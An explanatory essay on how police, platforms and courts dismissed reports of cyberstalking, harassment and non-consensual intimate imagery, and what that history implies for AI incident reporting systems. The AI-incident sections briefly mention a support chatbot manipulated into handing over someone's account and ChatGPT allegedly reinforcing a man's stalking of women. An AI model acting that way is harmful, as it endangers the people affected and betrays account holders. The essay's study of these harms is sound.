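# Why institutions dismiss new technological harms, and what this means for AI incident reporting

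## Early internet harms and the path a report takes

Dismissing a report of harm means rejecting it, downgrading it or leaving it unanswered without finding out whether it is true. People who complained of abuse on the early internet had their complaints dismissed by police, by internet companies and in public debate. Reports of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) now go to institutions that are often just as new to their subject, so the older cases can help show how such reports are mishandled.

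One of those cases appears in the Department of Justice's *Cyberstalking* (1999), a report by the US Attorney General. A man had been posting messages on the web that offered a couple's nine-year-old daughter for sex. The messages gave the family's home phone number and invited calls at any hour, and many people called. The parents went to their local police repeatedly, and the police advised them to change their number.

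That advice dealt with the phone calls but not with the posting or the man who could write another one. The couple then went to the FBI, which opened an investigation. The local police had no computer expert, and the officer on the case had never been on the internet and so probably had no way to check the complaint.

The Attorney General's report grew out of a campaign against domestic violence. On 26 February 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced $223 million in grants for police, prosecutors and women's shelters, and in the same statement he asked Attorney General Janet Reno to study online stalking (White House, *Vice President Gore Announces $223 Million in Grants*, 1999). Gore wanted strategies within 90 days because, he said, the internet was producing cases nobody had seen before. Reno took more than twice that long, delivering the report on 16 September. Reflecting that origin in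 domestic violence policy, the department treated cyberstalking as an old crime in a new medium, committed mostly by men trying to control women, often women who had left them. The department admitted that its evidence for this was largely anecdotal.

### The basic terms

Cyberstalking is the repeated use of electronic communication to threaten, harass or track a person. The Department of Justice's definition also depends on repetition, but the February announcement had referred to "persistent or unwanted" threats or harassment, which could cover a single nasty e-mail. A stalking law has to identify a pattern in acts that may each look minor, and an officer who reads one message sees hardly any of that pattern.

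*Addressing Cyber Harassment* (Citron, 2015) defines online harassment much like stalking, as persistent, repeated conduct that targets a particular person and is intended to cause, and does cause, severe emotional distress, often along with fear of physical harm. Citron, a law professor, uses the two terms interchangeably. Her own examples don't quite fit the definition. When the video-game critic Anita Sarkeesian raised money in 2012 for a series on sexism in games, a crowd of strangers sent her rape and death threats. Each of them might have written only once, so perhaps only Sarkeesian could clearly see the repetition.

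Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images, real or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without the consent of the person shown. The older popular name is "revenge porn". Citron prefers "nonconsensual pornography", which is a better term because "revenge" presumes a motive and implies that the victim did something to provoke it. She describes Holly Jacobs, a doctoral student who had exchanged nude photographs with a boyfriend. After they separated, the pictures appeared on more than 300 websites. Citron recalls that as late as 2007, commentators called this kind of abuse "no big deal" and told its targets to toughen up or go offline.

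### Six steps from harm to statistic

A person has to recognise a harm and then report it. An institution has to record the report, decide that it passes some threshold, and act. Finally, somebody has to count it. Different people control each step, and dismissal takes a different form at each.

| Step | Who controls it | What dismissal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The affected person, using whatever names the law and the press supply | The person concludes that it is not a crime, or not worth anyone's time |
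| Reporting | Whoever runs the channel: a police force, a platform, a company's support desk | No channel exists, nobody can find it, or it serves only customers |
| Recording, or intake | The desk officer, moderator or database editor who first reads the report | The person gets advice, and the institution keeps no record |
| Threshold | Legislators and company policy teams write it; police, prosecutors and moderators apply it | "Not serious enough", or "not our job" |
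| Action | Investigators, prosecutors, regulators, platform staff | The case sits untouched, or the person never hears what happened |
| Counting | Statistical agencies and, for AI, incident databases | The harm has no category, so it is missing from the totals |

The Department of Justice believed that most victims of cyberstalking never went to the police, some because they did not think the conduct was a crime and others because they expected not to be taken seriously. So when police dismiss reports, they also deter victims who have only heard about it. Victims who went to their internet provider instead could have trouble finding out how to complain. The department recommended clear complaint procedures that were also open to non-customers, which made sense because a stalker and a victim may use different providers.

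Recording a complaint and deciding whether it meets the threshold are easy to confuse, because the same officer often does both in one conversation. A force that records a complaint before deciding that no law covers it has a record to which later complaints can be added, while a force that only gives advice does not. The department did not say whether the police in the nine-year-old's case ever recorded the parents' visits. If they did not, they had no record of the earlier visits each time the parents returned.

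Authorities applied several kinds of threshold to reports. Most state stalking laws in 1999 required a credible threat of violence, and the department pointed out that a threat from far away might not seem credible even if the victim's fear was real. Some cases failed because neither the stalker's local authorities nor the victim's thought they could prosecute. According to Citron, federal agents told Jacobs they could do nothing because the attacks on her were not a matter of national security.

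Not every complaint that falls short of a threshold has been dismissed, though. The department itself thought that many annoying and even menacing things people do online are legal, and best left to individuals and service providers. A complaint is dismissed when nobody looks into it, so one that an official examines and finds minor has been judged rather than dismissed.

A report can also pass every test and still lead to no action. Jacobs had taken many of the photographs herself, which gave her a copyright claim. She sent websites formal requests to remove them, but most ignored her. In 1999 many internet providers did not tell customers what, if anything, they had done about a complaint, so customers could not tell a slow answer from a refusal.

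Counting is the last step in a report's path, and it affects every earlier step. The United States had no national figures on cyberstalking in 1999, so the Department of Justice used surveys of ordinary stalking, in which 1% of women and 0.4% of men had been victims in the previous year. Applying those rates to the more than 80 million American adults then online, and assuming equal numbers of men and women, would give roughly 560,000 victims a year. The department assumed that only a fraction of the offline rate applied online, estimated "tens or even hundreds of thousands" of victims, and called its estimate speculative.

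Better figures would have had to come largely from internet providers. Their trade group, the Commercial Internet Exchange, argued that the government should not require reporting unless the record fully justified it, and added that providers would find the data hard to collect. The first argument was circular, because proving there was a problem required the counts that reporting would have supplied.

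### AI incidents, near misses and who hears of them

Two definitions of an AI incident matter most because the best-known public records of AI harm use them. The first comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. This includes harm to people's physical or mental health, to the running of critical infrastructure, and to property, communities or the environment. It also includes breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. "Use" includes misuse, whether deliberate or not.

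The AI Incident Database, a public archive, uses a shorter definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played an important part. The word "alleged" is deliberate, because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether every claim is true. Unlike the 1999 police desk, they separate recording a claim from judging it. They still apply a threshold, which excludes a chatbot outage that only annoys its users. There must be a specific event, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

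A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses separately as "AI hazards", while the database counts them as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves violently until a worker cuts the power would qualify, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually would not, because the safeguard worked. The OECD's wording, which covers any event that could plausibly have led to an incident, appears to cover both cases. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count both harm events and near misses as incidents, and found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025.

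It is also unsettled how much harm makes one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unsolved questions when a single incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. The database has a single entry for the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. But Atherton and McGregor classify a study that finds a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue" and leave it out of the incident count. A continuing harm that affects many people and has no clear start is hard to record in a system that files by event.

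At present, almost anyone may receive a report. An affected person might send a bug report to the company, go to the police or talk to a journalist, and Sidhu and colleagues treat all of these as ways AI incidents come to light. Regulators also receive some reports, mostly from companies required by law to submit them. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, take submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor does not yet accept them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws only on news coverage, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep a few dozen at most. The monitor therefore misses any harm that no reporter covers.

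Companies seldom fill the gap in public. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from these three collections and matched 1,901 of them to the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents themselves. Such filings exist to inform investors, so this is weak evidence about what companies tell regulators in private, but it does suggest how much the public record depends on people outside the company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people harmed were often third parties, who never chose to use the system and may have no account or complaint button.

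### Harm by users and harm by systems

In the 1999 case, the web worked as its designers intended. A man used it to hurt a family, and the police could in principle find and charge him. Most early internet harms, including cyberstalking, harassment and NCII, also involved one person using technology to harm another.

Many AI reports instead describe harm that nobody intended and that the product at least partly caused. For example, a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, a facial recognition match leads police to arrest the wrong man, or a lawyer files a brief full of cases that a language model invented. Atherton and McGregor call these failures, and use "misuse" for deliberate harm. Their third category is security incidents, in which an attacker exploits the AI system itself, for instance by getting a support chatbot to hand over someone's account. They warn that the categories overlap.

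Both sorts are common in the records. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, tags about half of them as intentional, and that share has been rising. Malicious actors are the largest group, followed by system failures. These proportions depend, however, on who submits incidents and what the editors search for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that one batch of 148 new entries had a disproportionate number of incidents from Kosovo because he had decided to search the local press there. The same batch included 27 entries on scams and impersonation and 12 on synthetic sexual images, compared with 18 on vehicles, robots and other physical systems and 19 on errors in legal and other formal records.

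The difference changes what happens to a report. A stalking victim usually has some of the evidence, such as messages or posts, and can take it to police, whose job is to find offenders. Someone harmed by a system may have no offender to name, and the company that built or ran the system often holds the logs that would show what happened. That company may also be the one receiving the complaint, and it has its own liability to consider. It may not have already noticed the fault. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The history of cyberstalking and NCII is therefore a closer guide to deepfakes and AI-assisted scams than to a faulty diagnosis or a wrongful match.

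Some cases are both at once. In one entry from Atherton's batch, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a Pittsburgh man's stalking and threatening of women. Women in that position can report the man to the police, but they would have to take a complaint about the chatbot's part somewhere else, and they could hardly make one unless somebody had shown them the conversations.

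## Harms that fitted no name or legal category

People rarely report a harm until they recognise it as one, and institutions seldom act on a report that fits none of their categories. Some early victims of internet abuse did not think they had suffered a crime, while others knew what had happened to them but found that no legal offence covered it.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps by which an injury becomes a legal dispute. The first is naming, when a person comes to see an experience as an injury. The second is blaming, when the person decides that somebody else is at fault and that something could be done about it. The third is claiming, when the person takes the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asks for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if that party refuses even part of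 it, or delays in a way that the claimant takes for resistance.

Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers began to see their condition as a problem, although their lungs had been just as bad before. Even then, a sick worker had to hold the employer or the manufacturer responsible and then ask for money.

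Felstiner and colleagues thought most injuries drop out at these early steps. They admitted that naming is hard to study, because asking workers about their symptoms may change what they notice. They also suspected that free lawyers and small claims courts could widen inequality, because these help only people who already have a dispute. A complaint form has the same limit. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved, and so has nothing to report.

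### Sexual harassment before the term existed

*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) recounts the best-known case of a harm that had no name, that of Carmita Wood. Wood, a Black single mother of two, worked in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, where a professor kept touching her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits and an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were "personal". The state turned down her application and then her appeal.

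In 1975 Wood went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's women's group. Every member had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and, to advertise it, named the subject "sexual harassment". According to the transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out* (1975), Farley opened the meeting in Ithaca on 4 May by saying it was the first on the issue that she or anyone else knew of. Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work* then brought the term to newspaper readers. The article ran in the family and style section, but Karen Sauvigné, another organiser, credited it with putting sexual harassment "on the map".

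The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's failure at the benefits office her main example of hermeneutical injustice. *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (Fricker, 2006) presents this as an injustice in which unequal power distorts the shared concepts that people use to understand their social experience. Under her later definition, someone tries and fails to make an important experience intelligible, to themselves or to others, and a significant cause is that their group has had too little say in how society interprets such things. The second condition makes the failure unjust as well as unlucky. Women had little say over the rules on unemployment benefits, so it was no accident that those rules had no category for what had happened to Wood.

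Wood herself was probably not confused. Critics whom Clanchy cites point out that she took her problem to a feminist group, which suggests that she had a fair idea of what it was. In *Woman Alone*, Wood (1975) called it an issue that people had "only whispered about", which implies that they already knew of it. Working Women United's April 1975 press release, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, reported a ruling that sexual harassment and its physical effects were not "good cause" for leaving a job. If that is accurate, officials had by then heard what happened, and the gap was in the benefits rules at least as much as in Wood's vocabulary. However, her supporters wrote the release, so it is weak evidence of how the officials described the case.

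Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that people can also fail to recognise a harm because they have too many concepts, when a distorting concept crowds out an accurate one that everybody already has. Her example is Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford University who raped an unconscious woman. People knew the word "rapist", but the press usually portrays rapists as strangers or monsters, and Turner looked like a "golden boy". Similarly, people in Wood's time already had the word "flirting" for a professor's advances.

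Citron (2023), in *The Continued (In)visibility of Cyber Gender Abuse*, argues that online abuse met the same response as workplace harassment. Employers once told women who could not bear harassment to switch supervisors or find another job. The Department of Justice found that in the 1990s police told several victims of cyberstalking to turn off their computers. In both cases, the victim was expected to leave, while the abuser did not have to change anything. Citron adds that people also dismiss online abuse because many believe words and images on a screen cannot hurt anyone the way a physical attack does.

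Citron's account explains how trivialisation works better than it shows how common it is. She co-founded a victims' organisation, and much of her evidence on the police comes from people they failed to help. Gender also seems to explain the dismissal of some types of abuse better than others. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey that she cites, 33% of women under 35 reported sexual harassment online, against 11% of men that age. For online stalking, the figures were 13% of women and 9% of men, so an explanation of why police turned away stalking complaints must also apply to many men.

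Without a category, officials also had no file for collecting complaints. The Nation's *Truth, Light, and the Origins of the Fight Against Sexual Assault* describes how women who reported abuse to American colleges in the 1970s told whichever professor or dean they trusted. Colleges had no formal complaint process, so that person did not know that other students had complained about the same man. Each woman heard that the problem was hers to sort out.

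### Stalking laws that needed a threat or a direct message

Stalking, by contrast, had a name and a law. California passed the first American stalking statute in 1990, and by 1999 every state had one. But legislators had mostly been thinking of someone who follows, telephones or confronts the victim. Most statutes required a credible threat, which was a poor fit even offline because, as the Department of Justice pointed out, stalkers often make no open threat and frighten people through conduct that is alarming only in context. Only 16 states had stalking statutes that explicitly covered electronic communication, though general wording might cover it in some of the others. Some police told victims to come back if the stalker confronted or threatened them offline, as if nothing he did online could itself be a crime.

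A case in Los Angeles shows what such laws could miss. In chat rooms and on bulletin boards, a 50-year-old former security guard impersonated a woman who had rejected him. He posted messages saying that she fantasised about rape, and gave her address and telephone number. On at least six occasions men came to her door and said they wanted to rape her. The scheme did not require the guard to threaten or even contact her. California had only recently extended its stalking law to electronic communication, and in April 1999 he pleaded guilty to stalking and three counts of soliciting sexual assault.

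If he had lived in a state without such a law, federal prosecutors would have had trouble bringing a similar case, because each of the three main federal statutes had a gap.

| Federal statute | What it covered | Why such posts could fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate threats law, 18 U.S.C. 875(c) | A threat to injure someone, sent across state lines | An invitation to strangers need not contain a threat |
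| Telephone harassment law, 47 U.S.C. 223 | Anonymous calls or messages meant to annoy, abuse, harass or threaten | It reached only direct communication with the victim |
| Interstate Stalking Act of 1996 | Crossing a state line to harass or injure someone, and putting them in fear | A stalker at a keyboard does not travel |

In 1995 Jake Baker, a Michigan student, posted a story about raping and killing a woman he named after a classmate. Prosecutors charged him under the federal law against interstate threats. They based the final charges on e-mails he had exchanged with another man about such fantasies, and the court dismissed the case because it found no true threat. Harvard's *State and Federal Stalking Laws* cites the dismissal as evidence of the law's shortcomings. By 1999 federal prosecutors had received several dozen cyberstalking cases, usually from the FBI, but a number of these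 went back to state and local agencies because the conduct did not seem to break federal law.

Harassment by crowds exposed another legal gap, which covering electronic messages would not close. The federal stalking law required the same person or people to be responsible for several threats or posts. The Nation's *There Is No Constitutional Right to Harass Women Online* observes that the law offers the victim nothing when each member of a mob contributes only a little. Anita Sarkeesian received threats from such a crowd of strangers.

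### People v. Barber

New York prosecutors alleged that, in July 2013, Ian Barber posted naked pictures of his then girlfriend on Twitter and sent them to her employer and her sister. He told a detective that he had posted them but that she had known or agreed; she said she had not given permission. In *People v Barber*, Judge Statsinger (2014) called the alleged conduct "reprehensible" but dismissed all three charges. He thought this was the first time a New York court had considered criminal charges over "revenge porn", and he took his definition of the term from Wikipedia.

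At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they cover every element of the offence. Statsinger therefore did not have to decide who was telling the truth about permission. He found that even if the woman's account was true, prosecutors had not described a crime.

The first charge was aggravated harassment, which required communicating with a person in a way likely to annoy or alarm them, and intending to do so. Statsinger held that the communication had to reach the complainant from the defendant, or from people he had induced to contact her. Barber's conduct did not meet this test, because he had posted the pictures for his followers and sent them to two other people, and his girlfriend had come across the posts herself. In an earlier case, a court had upheld the charge against Kochanowski, who had a website made with suggestive photographs of his former girlfriend,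 her address and telephone number, and an invitation for strangers to contact her for sex. Strangers did contact her, and the court found that he had used them to reach her.

Barber's second charge was disseminating an unlawful surveillance image. For this offence, the picture had to have been obtained by secret filming or a similar intrusion, and the defendant had to know that. Prosecutors had alleged nothing about where Barber's pictures came from. If his girlfriend had taken them herself, as Holly Jacobs took many of hers, the offence would not have applied even if prosecutors had given more detail.

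The third charge was public display of offensive sexual material, under a 1971 law about places such as shop windows, newsstands and billboards. Statsinger found two elements missing. Nudity alone did not show that a picture appealed mainly to a "prurient interest in sex", and a post on Twitter was not a public display, because people had to subscribe or go looking for it. He called the posting and the e-mails "private acts". That is reasonable given the law's purpose, which was to protect passers-by from offensive sights, but it makes little sense to a woman whose employer and sister have both received the pictures.

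Prosecutors bear some of the blame because their complaint was thin. Statsinger said that a harassment charge based on the messages to the employer and sister would have needed more facts. But those facts would have concerned how Barber got the pictures or whom he meant to alarm. The woman objected that he had shown people her naked body without her consent, and none of the three offences covered that. Prosecutors had a closer match a few years later in *People v. Sime* (2018), also in the Criminal Court of the City of New York, where they charged the defendant with unlawful disclosure of an intimate image.

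### The dispute over "revenge porn"

By the time of Barber's case the conduct had a popular name, "revenge porn", but the name didn't help much in writing a law. Legislators who take the word "revenge" seriously may require proof that the offender meant to cause distress, and many offenders have no such aim. Citron cites a 2017 survey, which Holly Jacobs helped to write, in which 159 of 3,044 adults admitted sharing someone's sexual images without permission. Of those, 79% said they had wanted to share them with friends, and only 11% said they did it because they were upset with the person for some other reason. Respondents may have made their motives sound better than they were, but an offence that required proof of revenge would be hard to prove against most of them.

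The word "porn" causes a different problem by directing attention to how explicit a picture is, which was one of the questions on which the third charge against Barber failed. Citron notes that pictures on websites devoted to this material are often less explicit than pornography, and that the attraction for visitors is that the women did not consent.

In 2017 the British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley proposed "image-based sexual abuse" instead. The term covers both making and distributing private sexual images without consent, including secret filming and faked pictures, and classes them all as sexual offences. This breadth helps researchers and support services, which might otherwise treat each new technique as a separate problem. It helps legislators less, because they must still define secret filming, forgery and the sharing of genuine pictures separately.

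Advocates have not agreed on a replacement for the term "revenge porn". Citron once favoured "nonconsensual pornography" and now often writes of "intimate-privacy violations". The organisation she co-founded with Jacobs ran a Facebook page called End Revenge Porn, presumably because people knew that term. Advocates also differ over how much to stress gender. Citron calls the wider problem "cyber gender abuse", whereas *Revenge Porn Legislation Activists and the Lessons from Sexual Harassment Jurisprudence* suggests that advocacy can present revenge porn as a problem for all of society.

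### Which injuries courts count

Civil courts can turn people away for a related reason. To sue in a US federal court, a person must have suffered a "concrete" injury, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court applied that rule to people whom software had mislabelled. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses a check that compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned that he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the suit covered, and the Court let those people seek damages for the false alerts. By five votes to four, it held that the other 6,332 could not, because no third party had received their reports.

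Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared a file that nobody outside the company had seen to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. He asked whether the injury closely resembled one that American courts had traditionally recognised, a test that is hard for a new kind of harm to meet. Congress had given consumers a right to sue over carelessly kept files, but the majority held that Congress could not create a concrete injury simply by declaring one. Otherwise, Kavanaugh reasoned, private plaintiffs who had suffered nothing would be doing the government's job of enforcing the law.

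Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, in *Privacy Harms* (2022), object that privacy violations often cause each person only some anxiety, inconvenience or risk of something worse later, but affect a great many people. A court that looks for a substantial injury to each plaintiff can therefore miss a large total harm. They also argue that proof of harm should matter much less when a lawsuit aims to deter a careless company than when it aims to compensate victims. Kavanaugh would answer that deterrence is a task for regulators, which is a fair division of labour provided that a regulator hears about the errors. His ruling restricts who may sue in federal court, but it would not prevent an agency from recording all 8,185 alerts.

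Criminal courts also ask about the offender's state of mind. Over two years Billy Counterman, a stranger, sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer in Denver, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Some messages implied that he had been watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped performing live. Colorado prosecutors dropped the charges that depended on threats, and a jury convicted him of stalking that caused serious emotional distress. He appealed, arguing that he had not meant to threaten her, and the courts treated the case as one about threats even though those charges had been dropped.

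In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware of a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. Proof that a reasonable person would be afraid is no longer enough by itself. In 1999 the Department of Justice had recommended a test of reasonable fear because that test did not require an explicit threat.

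Citron criticises both the ruling and the hearing. Several of the messages sound harmless on their own, and at the hearing Colorado's attorney general explained that they had to be read together. Chief Justice John Roberts then picked out individual messages and asked him to say one of them "in a threatening way", and people in the courtroom laughed.

The ruling may do less damage than Citron fears. Recklessness is the least demanding mental state the Court considered requiring, and a man who opens a new account every time a woman blocks him can hardly say he thought his messages were welcome. He could still say he never realised they were frightening, and a deluded stalker might be telling the truth. Citron expects police to cite the ruling as a reason to drop cases, but she was writing five months after it and had little evidence. She does describe one woman's experience. After the ruling,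 the journalist Julia Ioffe felt she had to tell a man who had hounded her for five years that he scared her. He promised to stop but didn't, and said she had been "confusing".

### The case for narrow categories, and the reply

Three months after Barber's case ended, New York's highest court struck down the harassment provision behind his first charge. The provision criminalised any communication made with intent to annoy, and the judges found no fair reading that would narrow it enough, according to a summary of *People v. Golb* by the New York Appellate Digest (2014). Much political argument is meant to annoy somebody. Dunn writes in *The Annoying First Amendment Thicket of Aggravated Harassment* that police arrested Carlos Vives, a retired postal clerk, under the same law in 2002 after he mailed people religious material. If Statsinger had stretched the provision to cover Barber's conduct,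 he would have broadened a law that police had already used against Vives.

Fair notice is an equally serious concern. People are entitled to know in advance what the state can punish them for, and they could not learn from reading a 1971 law about billboards that it covered e-mail. Vague offences also let police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue, and they may well take up powerful people's complaints about their critics. Justice Elena Kagan added in her majority opinion in *Counterman* that the harm extends to people who are never prosecuted, because someone unsure where the line is may keep quiet about something lawful to avoid the cost of a trial. Even the Department of Justice, while asking for wider stalking laws in 1999, warned that careless drafting could deter political protest.

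Citron and Penney (2019) argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* that online abuse is largely an effort to silence its victims, and that it works. In a 2016 survey by the research institute Data & Society, 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment, as did 33% of men that age and 24% of older internet users. Whalen gave up singing in public. The *Counterman* majority worried at length about speakers who might censor themselves for fear of prosecution, but Citron is right that it gave no comparable weight to the speech of people silenced by threats.

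The fair notice objection also applies more strongly to stretching old laws than to writing new ones. A law against sharing intimate images without consent is far clearer about what it forbids than a ban on annoying messages. Citron reports that by 2023, 48 states had such laws, and that they had survived constitutional challenges under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply. In the 2017 survey, most of the people who admitted sharing images said they would not have done so if they had known it could be a crime. This may have been an excuse, but a clear law would at least have removed it.

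New laws come too late for the first victims, since a legislature cannot make Barber's conduct criminal after the fact. But the arguments for narrow legal categories concern punishment and liability, so they don't apply to recording complaints. If police and regulators keep the complaints that fit no category, legislators can later use them to see which category is missing.

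## Why police and other organisations disbelieved reports

Police sent people home even when a law covered what had happened to them, so gaps in the law cannot explain all of the dismissals. Many officers had never handled such a case. When the Department of Justice informally surveyed American law enforcement agencies for its 1999 report, most had never investigated or prosecuted a cyberstalking case.

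Specialist units saw many cases of cyberstalking. The Los Angeles District Attorney's stalking unit estimated that e-mail or other electronic communication was involved in about 20% of its roughly 600 cases. A computer crime unit in the New York police estimated that electronic threats and harassment made up almost 40% of its caseload, nearly all of it from the previous three or four years. These units would have seen more cases than most police anyway, because they were in big cities and other officers pass cases to specialist units. Still, it is hard to believe that cyberstalking was absent from most of the country.

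The department put much of the blame on a lack of training, and some officers' advice fits that explanation. Telling a victim to turn off her computer makes sense if the only harm is having to read unpleasant messages, but it doesn't stop a man from posting her address for strangers. The department also warned that a victim who blocks a stalker's messages may not learn of a threat until he turns up to carry it out. Police told some victims to come back after they had been threatened offline, which meant waiting for what they feared to happen.

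### The same advice fifteen years later

Police in England and Wales gave similar advice in the 2010s. *What I would have liked from the police*, a London Metropolitan University study from December 2025, draws on interviews with 53 people who had reported cyberstalking or online harassment to two police forces. The crimes dated from April 2014 to May 2016, and police had closed every case. Officers told one woman, whom the researchers call Isabel, "Stop looking and it won't bother you." They told another to switch off her Facebook account and a third to change her phone number, the same advice American police had given the parents of the nine-year-old girl in the 1990s.

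Police dismissed Isabel's report, though she said the officers were "all very nice". Gemma printed out her stalker's texts and e-mails and took them to the police station, where police told her that nothing had really happened. Elaine, whose stalker was a woman, felt that officers blamed her for encouraging the stalking. Imogen put up with messages for four years and reported only the last, in which the man threatened to burn down her house with her and her children inside. Like many of the others, she waited until she feared for her safety. Victims often waited because they expected that police would not take online abuse seriously.

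Some of the 53 praised the police. Kelly's officers went straight to the man's house and told him to stop. Alice waited two weeks while police tried to reach her harasser. During that time an officer rang to say that nothing had happened yet and to ask whether the harassment was continuing, and she said she felt much safer. Police had made no more progress in Alice's case at that point than in Dawn's, but Dawn heard nothing while she waited for them to find a man, and said she was "going out my mind".

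These interviews cannot show how common either experience was. The researchers invited 1,621 people and only about 3% took part, perhaps those with the strongest feelings. They found people to invite through police crime records, so they could not include anyone whom an officer had sent away without recording a crime, which probably left out some of the worst dismissals.

Police also continued to tell people to come back later. Refuge's *Intimate image abuse* describes women whose current or former partners had threatened to share intimate pictures. Officers told some of these women that police could do little until the man had shared them. The offence of sharing such pictures did not then cover threats, so the officers may have been right about the law, but they could still have recorded the threat. *Image-based sexual abuse*, which draws on 28 interviews with victims, criminal justice staff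 and others in England and Wales, also blames both the limits of the law and the way police treated victims.

### What officers knew about intimate images

In April 2015, England and Wales made it an offence to share someone's private sexual images without consent in order to cause distress. About two years later, Bond and Tyrrell (2018) surveyed 783 police officers and civilian staff for *Understanding Revenge Pornography*. They found that 94.7% had received no formal training in investigating the offence. Of the 41 who had, nearly half had taken an online tutorial. Four in five respondents did not know how to contact an internet company for evidence.

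Bond and Tyrrell also described five situations and asked whether each was illegal under the new law.

| Situation | Bond and Tyrrell's answer | Respondents who called it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| During a divorce, one partner sends out sexual images of the other on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger | Illegal | 96.2% |
| A man edits his ex-girlfriend's profile picture to show her naked and having sex | Not illegal | 66% |
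| Rapists film their assault on a woman and circulate the film | Illegal | 34.7% |
| A friend takes sexual images from a man's phone and posts them | Illegal | 49.6% |
| Someone posts pictures of a woman in her underwear | Not illegal | 30% |

The marking may be too harsh for the rape film and the stolen images, where the results look alarming. The offence required a purpose of causing distress, and neither description mentioned one. An officer might also have thought of the film as evidence of rape, a much more serious crime, and answered no to the narrower question.

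The answers about the faked picture are more informative, because two thirds of respondents wrongly thought the law protected the woman. People who considered this kind of abuse trivial would be unlikely to make that mistake. Of the 783 respondents, 607 agreed that it could lead to depression, anxiety, harassment, stalking and the breakdown of relationships. Respondents had volunteered, so they may have cared about the subject more than their colleagues did, but most of them evidently took the harm seriously and did not know what to do about it. Not knowing how to get evidence from Facebook, for example, may well lead an officer to suggest that a victim leave the site.

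### Strangers and former partners

Officers also have to judge how dangerous a stalker is, and experiments show a consistent bias in these judgements. Sheridan, Scott and Nixon, in *Police officer perceptions of harassment in England and Scotland*, gave 135 English and 127 Scottish officers a short story in which John sends Linda five to ten text messages a day for three months, keeps telephoning after she asks him to stop, and finally turns up at her home. The researchers changed only how the two knew each other, making John a former boyfriend, a colleague, or a stranger who had met Linda when she visited his office.

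On a scale from 0 to 10, English officers rated the likelihood that Linda would fear violence at 8.4 when John was a stranger and 6.5 when he was her former boyfriend. They also held her more responsible for encouraging a former boyfriend (2.1) than a stranger (0.4). Blame statistically accounted for part of the difference in how seriously they took his behaviour. Scottish officers thought police intervention less necessary overall, but did not blame Linda significantly more when John was her former boyfriend. Neither length of service nor experience of investigating stalking made a significant difference to officers' answers.

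Students respond in much the same way. Scott and Sheridan tested 334 of them in *'Reasonable' perceptions of stalking* and suggested that the "just world" hypothesis might explain the results. According to this hypothesis, people like to think that victims bring misfortune on themselves, because then anyone who behaves sensibly is safe. Another possible reason is that people learn to fear strangers as children and still believe as adults that strangers are the main threat.

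In real cases, former partners are generally more persistent and more violent than strangers, according to national victim surveys and other studies that Scott, Gavin and colleagues cite in *The attribution of responsibility in cases of stalking*. Scott and Sheridan report that former partners are also less likely to be convicted. Of the 1,621 people whom the London Metropolitan researchers invited, 51.4% had reported a former partner. The officers in the experiment therefore gave lower ratings to the most common kind of case, which also tends to be the most dangerous.

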